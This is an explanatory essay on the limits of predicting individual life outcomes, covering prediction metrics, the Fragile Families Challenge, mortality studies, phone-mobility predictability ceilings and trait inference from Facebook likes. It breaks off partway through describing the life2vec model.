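# How predictable individual people are, and whether overestimating it drives AI surveillance and misplaced trust

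## What it means to predict a person, and how success is scored

Predicting a person means using information about them today to say what they will do, or what will happen to them, later. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) traces speculation about such prediction back at least to Cicero's *On Divination* of 44 BCE. Doctors routinely forecast how a patient will fare, landlords whether a tenant will pay, and judges whether a defendant will turn up for trial. There is growing interest in using algorithms trained on large datasets to make these forecasts.

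One question is how well anyone, with any data and any model, can predict what a particular person will do or how that person's life will go. Another is whether governments, companies and ordinary people credit AI with more predictive power than it has, and whether that belief, more than AI's actual accuracy, explains why surveillance spreads and why people trust AI judgments too much. "Control" in this debate means using AI to control people, not developers' control of AI systems.

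Even specialists can misjudge how accurate predictions about people will be. Matthew Salganik, a Princeton sociologist who co-organised a large prediction contest, used to ask audiences to guess the results by a show of hands before he revealed them. In an interview, *Prediction, Machine Learning, and Individual Lives* (Salganik, Maffeo and Rudin, 2020), he recalls that machine-learning audiences often expected more accuracy than social scientists did, and that policy makers often had very high expectations. The results had surprised him as well. These are impressions from talks, not survey findings, but they are a good reason to define what a score means before arguing about whether it is high.

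### Four tasks that share a name

People who say that humans are predictable and people who say that they aren't are often talking about different tasks.

One kind of prediction concerns a person's routine, such as where they will be in an hour. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Song and co-workers on phone users' movements between cell towers, which put the best achievable accuracy for predicting the next location at up to 93 percent.

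Another kind of prediction is about an answer, such as what someone will say if a survey asks whether they trust the courts. The answer can come almost immediately after the information used to predict it, and the person only has to pick an option.

A life outcome is something that happens to a person over months or years. Lundberg and colleagues define the task of predicting one by the information about the person (the "features"), the outcome, the time between them, and the sample of past cases from which a model can learn. Their example uses 12,942 survey items that researchers collected between a child's birth and age 9 to predict the child's school grades at 15. Other people's decisions, illness and luck can affect those grades during the six years in between.

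The last task is to predict a rare act, such as a killing, either shortly or long before it happens. This is hard because the right answer for nearly everybody is "no".

A small change in the question can also turn an easy prediction task into a hard one. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that someone's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for three elections ahead, and that predicting *whether* someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting *when*. So the claim that "AI can predict people with 90 percent accuracy" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which people, what is being predicted about them, how far ahead, and 90 percent of what.

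### Scoring a quantity: R² and skill

When the outcome is a quantity, like a grade average or an income, the usual score is R². Start with the laziest forecast there is, which is to guess the average for everyone. Square each miss and add them up. Then do the same for the model, using people it has never seen. R² is the share of the lazy forecast's squared error that the model gets rid of:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

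A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. A model can score below 0 if it has learned patterns that don't hold for new people.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, computed this score for 484 outcomes at age 15 among children from large American cities and their families. The median R² was 0.03, and R² was zero or below for 31 percent of the outcomes.

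R² measures the reduction in squared errors, so it overstates how much a model reduces the typical error. According to *Notes on linear regression analysis* (Nau, 2014), the standard deviation of the errors equals the standard deviation of the outcome times the square root of 1 − R². At an R² of 0.03, that square root is about 0.985, so the typical error is 1.5 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. At 0.20 it is about 11 percent smaller, and halving it takes an R² of 0.75. If guessing the average typically misses students' grades by 0.70 of a point, a model with an R² of 0.03 would miss by 0.69, and one with an R² of 0.20 by 0.63.

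In a simple regression, R² is the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome, so an R² of 0.20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. That is high enough to be useful for ranking a group of students, but far too low to tell one student what grades to expect.

R² also can't show whether a complicated model was worth building. To judge that, Cantrell and colleagues use *skill*, a measure from weather forecasting that gives a forecaster credit only for beating a crude rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". They subtract the R² of a model that uses a single piece of information from the R² of the best of their machine-learning procedures, which gives a median skill of 0.01.

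The teenagers' height shows how R² and skill differ. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62. A simple model that used only the child's sex reached 0.33, so the skill was 0.29, which is unusually high. But when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the simple model, it also reached 0.62, which reduced the skill to zero. Searching thousands of candidate models had produced no better predictions than sex and earlier height alone. Skill always depends on which simple model the researchers choose for comparison.

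### Scoring a yes or no, and the base rate

Many predictions concern an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a birth (the subject of a recent Dutch prediction challenge), an eviction or a killing. A model that flags people for such an event can flag some wrongly and miss others it should have flagged. Its *precision* is the share of the people it flagged who were flagged correctly. Its *recall* is the share of the people it should have flagged that it did flag. If a model correctly flags 20 people, wrongly flags 30 and misses another 20, its precision is 40 percent and its recall is 50 percent.

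The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 0.44 in this case. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 score by flagging everyone.

How these measures behave depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of a population to whom the predicted thing happens. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 will commit a certain act, and a test correctly classifies 90 percent of those who will commit it and 90 percent of those who will not. The test is applied to 100,000 people.

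- 100 of them will commit the act. The test flags 90 and misses 10.
- 99,900 of them will not. The test clears 89,910 and flags 9,990.

That makes 10,080 flagged people, of whom 90 would commit the act, so precision is just under 0.9 percent, or about 1 in 112. Precision is this low even when the test works as intended, because the harmless group is so large that one tenth of it far outnumbers nine tenths of the dangerous group.

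The argument predates machine learning. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) used it to argue against locking up mentally ill people on the grounds that they might be dangerous. They assumed a test that was 95 percent effective, which would identify 95 of the 100 future killers but also flag 4,995 people who would never kill. To reach a precision of even one half in the 90 percent example, the test would have to correctly classify 99.9 percent of the harmless people.

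The table shows the 90 percent test's scores on two populations, alongside those of a rule that never flags anyone. For R², each person's forecast is the share of their group, flagged or unflagged, that actually commits the act.

| Measure | The test, where 1 in 1,000 will act | The test, where 1 in 2 will act | Flagging nobody, where 1 in 1,000 will act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people judged correctly | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
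| Recall | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 90% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 |
| R² | 0.007 | 0.64 | 0 |

The first row shows what most people mean by "accuracy", and the useless rule scores highest on it. The middle column matters in practice because researchers often build and evaluate models on samples in which half the people had the event. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, warn that high precision in some of the studies they reviewed may be an artefact of this design.

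Their review also pooled 53 studies of real machine-learning models, most of them at high or unclear risk of bias. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, models predicting suicide had a recall of 45 percent and correctly classified 95 percent of the people who did not die by suicide. At a base rate of 0.7 percent, their precision was 6 percent.

Precision can vary widely with the base rate alone. A test's recall, divided by the share of people it wrongly flags among those who won't have the event, gives a multiplier. The odds of the event for a flagged person are the odds before the test times that multiplier. For the 90 percent test, the multiplier is 9. Spittal and colleagues use a multiplier of 10, about what they found for suicide. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, precision would be 0.1 percent. With the same multiplier,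 precision for repeat self-harm would be 66 percent among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16 percent of whom do so again within a year.

### Ranking people and knowing a person

Statistics can still help predict rare events. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) makes about the best case for this. The researchers used Chicago police records to build a model that predicted who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, almost 17 percent were shot in that period, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

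This is a remarkable ranking, but it says little about any one of those 500 people, since about 83 percent of them did not become victims. The list also missed most victims. Chicago had 4,244 shooting victims in the period, and the top 500 included roughly 2 percent of them. Heller and colleagues add that predictions can be right on average for every demographic group and still rank individuals in the wrong order.

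Whether 17 percent is good enough depends on how the list is used. The researchers calculate that a programme able to halve the risk for those 500 people could cost up to $190,900 per person and still pay for itself, and a man who gets help he didn't need loses little. But Livermore and colleagues, who considered detention, thought it clear that nobody could justify locking up all 5,090 people their imaginary test picked out.

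Livermore and colleagues warned their legal readers not to assume that statistics deal only in groups while a person with insight can know the individual. Of about 60 studies they knew of, one showed a clear advantage for clinical judgment over statistical prediction.

Lundberg and colleagues explain why the contrast is misleading. A model must give two people with identical data the same prediction. If squared error is the measure, the best prediction is the average outcome of everyone who shares those data. Every forecast about an individual is therefore an estimate about a group, whether software or an experienced social worker makes it. Groups differ in how much their members' outcomes vary. If nearly all members have the same outcome, knowing the group is about as good as knowing the person.

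### Chance and ignorance

People with identical data may have different outcomes because of chance, or because they differed in ways that nobody had recorded. Statisticians call error from chance *aleatoric* and error from missing knowledge *epistemic*. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all uncertainty as missing knowledge when he imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain.

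Lundberg and colleagues divide the error along a different line, which is easier to work with:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* is the spread of outcomes among people whose recorded data are identical. *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction and their true average outcome. A better algorithm or more past cases can reduce only the learning error. Reducing irreducible error requires changing the task, for instance by recording something new about each person.

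One boy in the study, whom the researchers call Charles, shows how missing information can look like chance. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for him, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and in the term when his grades were measured, he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother found out, and his grades recovered. His low grades would have looked like chance to anyone who only had data from before he turned nine, but not to someone who saw what he was doing in the basement.

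Yan and Rahal object to the word "irreducible" because what counts as irreducible always depends on the information available. They argue that true chance is only what would remain after perfect measurement and a perfect model. Nobody can observe that remainder separately or say how close today's scores are to the limit. They worry that careless claims of unpredictability will discourage useful interventions.

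They are right that a low score never proves that the rest is luck. But if the limit is unknowable, their suggestion that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future" has no more support than a claim that they never will be. Whether the remaining error comes from missing information or from chance hardly matters to an official who must decide today from a fixed file, because the official can't predict the person any better either way. It matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to collect more data, which can supply missing information but can't remove chance.

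A task's *predictability ceiling* is the best score any model could reach on it with the information specified. Researchers can estimate this ceiling for routines. Suppose a woman goes home 70 percent of the time after a certain sequence of places. Guessing "home" is then right 70 percent of the time, and no algorithm with the same record can do better. Averaging over all such sequences gives the ceiling. Song and co-workers estimated it from how repetitive each person's record was, so their 93 percent is a limit, not the accuracy of a working system. As Xu and colleagues note, researchers can use the gap between a ceiling and current accuracy to judge whether better algorithms are worth the effort.

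Researchers can't make this kind of estimate for life outcomes, because each child goes from age nine to fifteen only once. They can only estimate a lower bound on the ceiling, by trying many models and keeping the best score. For school grades, the best R² was 0.19, from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest Salganik helped run. The ceiling for that task is therefore probably at least about 0.19, but they can't tell from the score alone how much higher it might be.

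## The case that individual lives are hard to predict

The R² of 0.19 for school grades came from a contest whose organisers wanted to ensure that a poor score couldn't be blamed on one team's choice of method. The contest used data from sociologists who had been following several thousand families, each with a child born in a large American city around 2000, and who had deliberately recruited many unmarried parents. They interviewed mothers and fathers around the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. By age 9 they were also questioning teachers and the children. On home visits they tested the children's vocabulary and reading, weighed and measured them, and took notes on the home and the neighbourhood.

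*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which ran after researchers had interviewed families when the children were 15 but before outsiders could see the answers. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, plus the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

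The organisers chose six outcomes. For the child, these were grade average and "grit", a measure of perseverance. For the household, they were eviction and material hardship, such as going hungry or falling behind on bills. For the child's main caregiver, they were losing a job and taking part in job training. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning.

The best entries reached an R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction and job training, and 0.03 for layoffs. At an R² of 0.05, the typical error is only 2.5 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. Even these scores are slightly too high, because the organisers used the same families to pick the best of 160 entries and to grade it.

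An ordinary regression on four variables scored only slightly below the winning entries and beat many of the others. A specialist picked the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, all recorded at the birth, and an age-9 measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams could extract very little from the remaining 12,938 variables.

The entries also made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries hardly helped. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction technique.

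Every method was accurate for most families and wrong about the same few, as Garip observes in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, a commentary published alongside the results. This pattern is good evidence that no team had found a signal the others missed, but it doesn't show that those few families were inherently harder to understand. Garip asks whether surveys miss something essential about them. They may, but models that had learned almost nothing would produce the same pattern. Suppose 6 percent of families face eviction and every team gives every family a probability of about 6 percent. Every team's squared error is then about 0.88 for each evicted family and less than 0.004 for each of the others. This fits what Salganik and colleagues found, since the large errors were for families who went through an eviction or a layoff and for children with unusually high or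 low grades.

### From six outcomes to 484

With only six outcomes, the organisers could have happened to choose ones that were hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues, a team that includes Salganik, checked this using data on the same families. They started with all 1,616 variables in the main age-15 file, added 41 composite scales and two outcomes from the Challenge, and removed 1,175 that would have made comparisons difficult, including several hundred questions that only some respondents had to answer. That left 484 outcomes, ranging from how many school-day breakfasts a teenager eats to whether the home is dark inside.

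For each outcome, the researchers combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting variables and 17 types of model. With different settings for each type, this came to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. Some of that many models will score well by luck, so the researchers chose the best one using one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another, rotating the parts until every family had been used for testing.

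The median R² was 0.03, as mentioned earlier. Some outcomes were far more predictable, and the table lists the most predictable ones, leaving out near-duplicates such as a second measure of height. The one-variable model regresses each outcome on the single variable that tracked it most closely.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the winning model | R² of the one-variable model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
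| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Skin colour, as judged by the interviewer | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

These are mostly things that persist. Heavy nine-year-olds tend to become heavy fifteen-year-olds, and prosperous households tend to stay prosperous. Whether the caregiver has *ever* smoked regularly is a little further down the list, with an R² of 0.47, and for many caregivers that was settled before the child turned nine. Such forecasts are accurate because little has changed, and a very simple model can make them. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, with a median R² of 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. The one-variable model beat the elaborate procedure for 31 percent of all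 outcomes, which Cantrell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing the best model from limited data.

The skill for height, which looks like an exception in the table, disappears once the simple model also includes height percentile at age 9, as explained earlier. The results were similar for the height that teenagers reported themselves. Sex alone gave 0.31, adding height percentile at age 9 raised this to 0.58, and the best model in the whole search gave 0.61.

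Beyond persistence, the researchers found only loose patterns. Outcomes about parents had a median R² of 0.11, against 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. This gap remained among outcomes that no earlier survey had measured, so parents having answered the same questions before does not fully explain it. Composite scales (median 0.06) were somewhat more predictable than other outcomes (0.02), as one would expect if good and bad days partly cancel out in an average. Fifteen-year-olds may be unusually hard to predict, so a median dominated by outcomes about them could understate how predictable adults are.

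### How much better could a model do?

The study has limits, and its authors list most of them. They used off-the-shelf methods that were standard in free software when they began, and they were already settling their list of outcomes in 2022. Each model could use at most 50 variables, chosen by how closely each one tracked the outcome by itself, so a variable that matters only in combination with another could easily have been dropped. Someone who spent months on a single outcome might predict it better.

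The Challenge partly answers this, because 160 teams worked on a handful of outcomes. Of the five outcomes that both studies covered, the winning Challenge scores were slightly higher for four, but all five were within the automated procedure's margin of error. So hand-crafting by many teams brought little or no improvement over automation, at least with the methods of 2017.

Cantrell and colleagues did not try newer methods called tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. Developers train these models in advance on a wide variety of prediction problems in table form so that they can adapt to a new table with few cases, as in this study. The researchers think such models might improve accuracy, but they call the size of the improvement an open empirical question. The study therefore does not measure how well the best AI of late 2026 could predict outcomes for these families.

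The sample is also small. All the published results come from 2,121 families, or fewer for outcomes with missing answers. Larger samples can raise accuracy, with diminishing returns, though in a recent contest to predict births, a small survey gave better predictions than a large population register. The researchers have set aside the other 2,121 families for a single final test after peer review, which guards against tuning their procedure to one sample. If the results agree, they will rerun everything on all 4,242 families. The current results are therefore provisional, but their close match with the Challenge makes a large reversal unlikely.

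For practical uses, how far ahead one predicts may matter more than any of this. The study predicted outcomes six years ahead, while child-protection agencies and similar services often want predictions for the next few weeks or months, when less can intervene. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as predictions extend further ahead, but don't know how quickly. In another respect, their task was easier than an agency's. Their models learned from and predicted the same cohort over the same period, whereas an agency must apply patterns from past cases to future ones, after the economy or the law may have changed.

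In 2020, Salganik and colleagues recommended that officials considering a complex model first check whether it is accurate enough for the decision at hand and whether it beats a simple model or an expert by enough to justify its cost. They wanted these checks done on the government records that agencies actually use, but noted that legal and privacy rules often prevent researchers from accessing them.

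### What the surveys missed

Low scores don't show why prediction fails, so researchers interviewed some of the families whose children the winning model had got wrong. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports on 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families across three cities. The researchers deliberately over-represented children whose grades were much higher or lower than predicted, and included some whose grades were close to the prediction. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

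Charles, whose grades dipped during his term in the basement, was one of these children, and Bella was another. Her parents had finished high school, married soon after she was born and held steady jobs, and her mother remembered an easy, friendly child. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, report that her predicted grade average was 3.06 and her actual one was 1.50. Between the age-9 and age-15 surveys, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Left more or less without a parent, Bella began fighting at school and later dropped out. Data collected up to age 9 could not have included any of these events.

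In other cases the information existed but nobody had asked for it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school in the mornings, and an aunt gave her mother a steady job. Her grandparents supplied an address in a better school district and eventually rebuilt their basement for the two of them to live in. The model predicted a grade point average of 3.04, and Lola reported 3.75.

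A question can also be too coarse. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights, being put out of the house, and crying at school after her mother hinted that she might not live long. In the model's data, her answer was identical to that of every other child who chose that option. The model predicted an average of 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

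Lundberg and colleagues class all of these as sources of irreducible error. The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing survey questions that would have improved the predictions much, because what mattered was different in each family. In one it was a neighbour, and in another it was a landlord who built a home gym for a tenant's son. No survey could include enough questions to capture every such thing.

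Asking more questions would also tend to increase learning error, because the more detailed the data are, the fewer people have the same answers. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, the number of possible combinations would have nearly 3,900 digits, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Experts can narrow the possibilities, but not by enough. Even if they cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only effects of single variables and of pairs, a model would still have to estimate 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children. So unless the survey also adds a great many families, more questions may increase learning error as much as they reduce irreducible error. This is the main argument for pessimism because it gives a reason to expect low scores from surveys in general, while the Challenge could report them for only six outcomes.

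The interviews are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Families already knew how things had turned out, and people looking back on a bad year will usually find a cause for it. Many children lose a parent and keep up their grades, so even a model given data on the death might not have predicted Bella's 1.50. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the gap, and interviews with 40 families aren't enough to determine how much of the total error comes from each source. Bella's case also illustrates Yan and Rahal's point about tasks, since a forecast made a year after her father's death would probably have been easier.

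Lundberg and colleagues expected predictions of life outcomes in long-running surveys to usually have low accuracy, except where an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one or where the horizon is very short, such as a day. The 484-outcome study supports much of this, since its most predictable outcomes are mainly ones that persist. However, it isn't independent confirmation, because both studies use the same families and Salganik worked on both.

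### Adults and other countries

Studies by other teams, using other data, found partly similar results. In *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, Kuikka (2026) used Finland's population registers to predict long-term employment and unemployment. Flexible models based on decision trees did better than standard regression. But their good overall accuracy came from the employed majority, and they misclassified most of the unemployed, the people an employment service would want to find.

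The most accurate predictions are of outcomes in middle age. In *Social Rigidity Across and Within Generations*, Zheng and Cheng (2025) used about 4,000 variables to predict Americans' mid-life wages, incomes and occupational status, and improved on guessing the average by 10 to 50 percent, depending on the outcome. Wages and occupational prestige were more predictable than total personal or family income. If the upper figure is an R² of 0.5, as later researchers have read it, the typical error shrinks by about 29 percent. That is much better than any Challenge team's result. Much of the improvement came from knowing people's pay, employment and occupation early in their careers, so this looks like the same persistence that made household income predictable. Even if such forecasts aren't scientifically interesting, lenders and insurers can use them when they are accurate.

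Economic outcomes are even harder to predict from childhood alone, without information about a person's early career. *Rags or Riches?* (Hastings and Parolin, 2026) used childhood circumstances to predict adult outcomes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and South Korea. Education was more predictable than economic outcomes, and whether someone would move up or down the income ladder was much less predictable than where they would end up. In the American data, adding race, wealth, a parent's imprisonment and other variables improved the predictions only slightly.

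They also found that poverty was far more predictable in the United States than in the other countries, which complicates the claim that lives are inherently unpredictable. Sociologists have long treated predictability as a sign of a rigid society. Where the circumstances of people's birth determine more of their lives, a model that includes those circumstances will predict more accurately. A low R² therefore depends on the society as well as the method, and it could rise without any advance in AI if people's chances came to depend more on their parents.

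### Large gaps between groups, little certainty about anyone

Length of life is a useful test because it is well known to differ between social groups. In *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (2026), Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues tested 12 models and more than 150 predictors on data from a long-running survey of older Americans. Machine learning did about as well as classical statistics. According to *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), a summary from MPIDR, the German demographic institute where the project began, the models were fairly good at ranking people by risk but left most of the variation between individual lifespans unexplained. They were less accurate for men, Black Americans and people with little education.

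Part of that ranking ability comes from age, since 85-year-olds tend to die sooner than 60-year-olds. Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, removed this advantage by studying 121,000 men who were all born in 1910. They tried to predict each man's age at death from facts in the 1940 census, including his education, income, race, occupation and marital status. College graduates outlived men with only elementary schooling by nearly three years on average. Yet the best model explained only 1.3% of the variance in age at death (R² = 0.013), and nearly all its predictions fell between ages 76 and 82.

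A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Two groups of equal size have average lifespans 3 years apart, with a standard deviation of 7 years within each group. Each group's average is 1.5 years from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 1.5² = 2.25, while the variance within them is 7² = 49. Group membership therefore explains 2.25 ÷ 51.25, or about 4 percent, of the total variance. If lifespans follow a bell curve, a random member of the longer-lived group will outlive a random member of the other about 62 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The real figure is lower than 4 percent, presumably because most of the men had an education between those extremes.

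This was a hard task because the census held no medical information, the men were about 30 when it was taken, and the study covers only those who lived to at least 64. But prediction is still difficult with better information and a shorter horizon. Breen and Seltzer cite earlier work that used the insurance claims of elderly Medicare patients to predict death within 12 months. Even the patients at highest risk had less than a 25 percent chance of dying in that time.

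The same arithmetic helps explain why researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data by 2020, yet no one in the Challenge could use those data to predict the families' lives with any accuracy. Salganik and colleagues concede that social scientists may understand less than they believed. Alternatively, prediction may be a poor test of understanding, or existing knowledge may be sound but lack a theory of why outcomes vary so much, like the one meteorologists have for the weather. Garip argues that researchers can understand people without being able to predict them. They can measure a gap in school performance between racial groups, or estimate how education affects earnings, without being able to forecast any one person's grades or pay. Even with a perfect forecast, they would still need to work out what caused an outcome before they could design a way to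 change it.

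## The case that people are highly predictable

In response to these results, people who think lives are predictable can reasonably point out that the Fragile Families data covered only a few thousand families and recorded little of what happened between interviews. The usual methods also treat a life as a row in a table, where losing a job before a divorce can look the same as losing it afterwards. And most of daily life is habit: people sleep at home, commute to the same workplace and eat in the same few places. On this view, earlier models failed because they had too little data and ignored the order of events, so a model with a continuous record should do much better.

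In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) mention the 160-team contest and reply that, with detailed day-by-day records, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". The best-known number in favour of predictability is older and comes from mobile phones.

### The 93 percent ceiling

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of billing records from 50,000 people who used their phones at least once every two hours on average. Each call revealed the nearest tower, which placed the caller within about 3 square kilometres. The researchers divided each person's record into hours and asked how often the best possible algorithm could correctly predict the person's tower for the next hour.

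They first measured how uncertain each person's whereabouts were, using *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. The typical user visited about 64 places, so someone who moved among them at random would have an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Real people have favourite places and visit them in a regular order. Once the researchers took this into account, the typical entropy was only 0.8 bits, the same as choosing at random between 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 places.

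To estimate this figure, they used a method from data compression. For each hour in a record, the method measures the shortest sequence of places starting at that hour that hasn't occurred before. In a repetitive record these sequences are long, and the entropy is low.

The next step turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a person has N places, and the best guess about the next hour is right with probability Π. For a given Π, uncertainty is greatest when the other N − 1 places are all equally likely, so the person's entropy S can't be higher than it would be in that case. The ceiling is the Π that solves

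S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The other term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − Π. The right-hand side gets smaller as Π rises, so a higher success rate would require a lower entropy than the person actually has.

For someone with 50 places and Π = 0.93, the sum is:

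- H(0.93) = 0.93 × 0.105 + 0.07 × 3.837 ≈ 0.366
- 0.07 × log₂ 49 = 0.07 × 5.615 ≈ 0.393
- S ≈ 0.76 bits

So if a person has 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, no algorithm working from the same record can be right more than 93 percent of the time. With an entropy of 2 bits, the limit would be about 78 percent.

Song and colleagues found that most people's predictability ceilings were close to 93 percent, and nobody's was below 80 percent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten. When the researchers used only how often each person visited each place, ignoring the order and timing of visits, the typical ceiling was only about 30 percent. This suggests that models lose useful information when they ignore order.

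The result was only about which cell tower a phone would be near, but the researchers' university announced it under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (Northeastern University, 2010).

The ceiling is also uncertain, partly because the researchers had to extrapolate from incomplete records. For the typical user, about 70 percent of hours had no calls. The researchers checked their method on 100 people with complete records. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the compression method usually overestimates entropy, especially for short records, which makes the ceiling too low. Xu and colleagues describe a correction by Smith and co-workers that works in the opposite direction. It counts only the places a person could reach in one step, which makes N smaller and lowers the ceiling,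 to between 81 and 85 percent according to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016).

Working models can get close to such ceilings when the task is coarse. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu and co-workers estimated a ceiling of 88 percent for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models that predict each place from the preceding ones were right 87 percent of the time for one class of trajectories and 95 percent for another. The higher figure can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling is an average over everyone, and perhaps because the compression method underestimates it. Cuttone and colleagues note that these models only had to predict the county where someone would end the day.

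### Staying put and moving on

It is easy to predict where someone will be in an hour mostly because people usually stay put. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, showed this with location traces from the phones of 604 people, mostly students at a Danish university. Using one-hour steps and squares 1.7 kilometres across, to match the earlier study, they found that the highest accuracy any model could reach was 95.5 percent. Always guessing that the person would stay put was right 88.3 percent of the time. People moved in the other 11.7 percent of hours, so even a model that reached the ceiling and predicted every stay correctly would miss more than a third of the moves.

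Ikanovic and Mollgaard then reduced each trace to a list of places, counting a stay of any length as one entry, so that predicting someone would stay put no longer counted. The ceiling for predicting the next place fell to 71.1 percent. A simple model that picked whichever place had most often followed the current one was right only 39.8 percent of the time.

Cuttone and colleagues studied 454 people from the same experiment and got similar results, with a ceiling of 68 percent and an actual accuracy of about 40 percent. They found that one of the main reasons for the low accuracy was that 20 to 25 percent of moves were to places the person had never been, which a model based only on past places can't predict. Over a year, participants visited about 200 places on average, 70 percent of them only once. Because both studies drew on the same group of students, they don't show how well the lower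 figures apply to people with more regular lives.

Both ceilings are correct. The higher one is relevant to a phone company planning network capacity or anyone trying to find a person at a given hour, while the lower one is relevant to predicting what the person will do when they leave the house.

### Traits from Facebook likes

Online habits also reveal what people are like. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, inferred the traits of about 58,000 American volunteers from their Facebook likes. For traits with two values, they reported the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

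The AUC was 0.95 for telling Black users from white users, 0.93 for men from women, 0.88 for gay men from straight men, and 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans. It was only 0.60 for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. Personality was harder to predict than most of these traits. The correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores was 0.43 for openness to experience and about 0.3 for conscientiousness. The correlation for openness corresponds to an R² of 0.18, about the same as the best result for school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge.

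*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model of this kind with people who knew the user. The model's judgments correlated on average at 0.56 with users' own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for a friend's. The model needed about 10 likes to do better than a work colleague and about 300 to do better than a spouse. This is an impressive result, but friends' judgments are a fairly low standard, and an R² of 0.31 (0.56 squared) still leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

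Both studies inferred things that were already true of people when the researchers collected the data. Knowing that someone is extraverted may help forecast what they will do, but it isn't itself a forecast.

### Lives as sentences

Savcisens and colleagues tried to forecast what would happen to people. Danish registers record every resident's jobs, pay, benefits and hospital contacts, with exact dates. The researchers used them to build life2vec, a *transformer*, which is the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. A transformer learns how each item in a sequence relates to the others. They built it in three steps:

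1. They turned each register entry into a short "sentence" of code words. A pay record might become an industry, a town, one of 100 income bands and a type of job. Each sentence carries a date and the person's age, and a person's sentences from 2008 to 2015, in order, make up a life.
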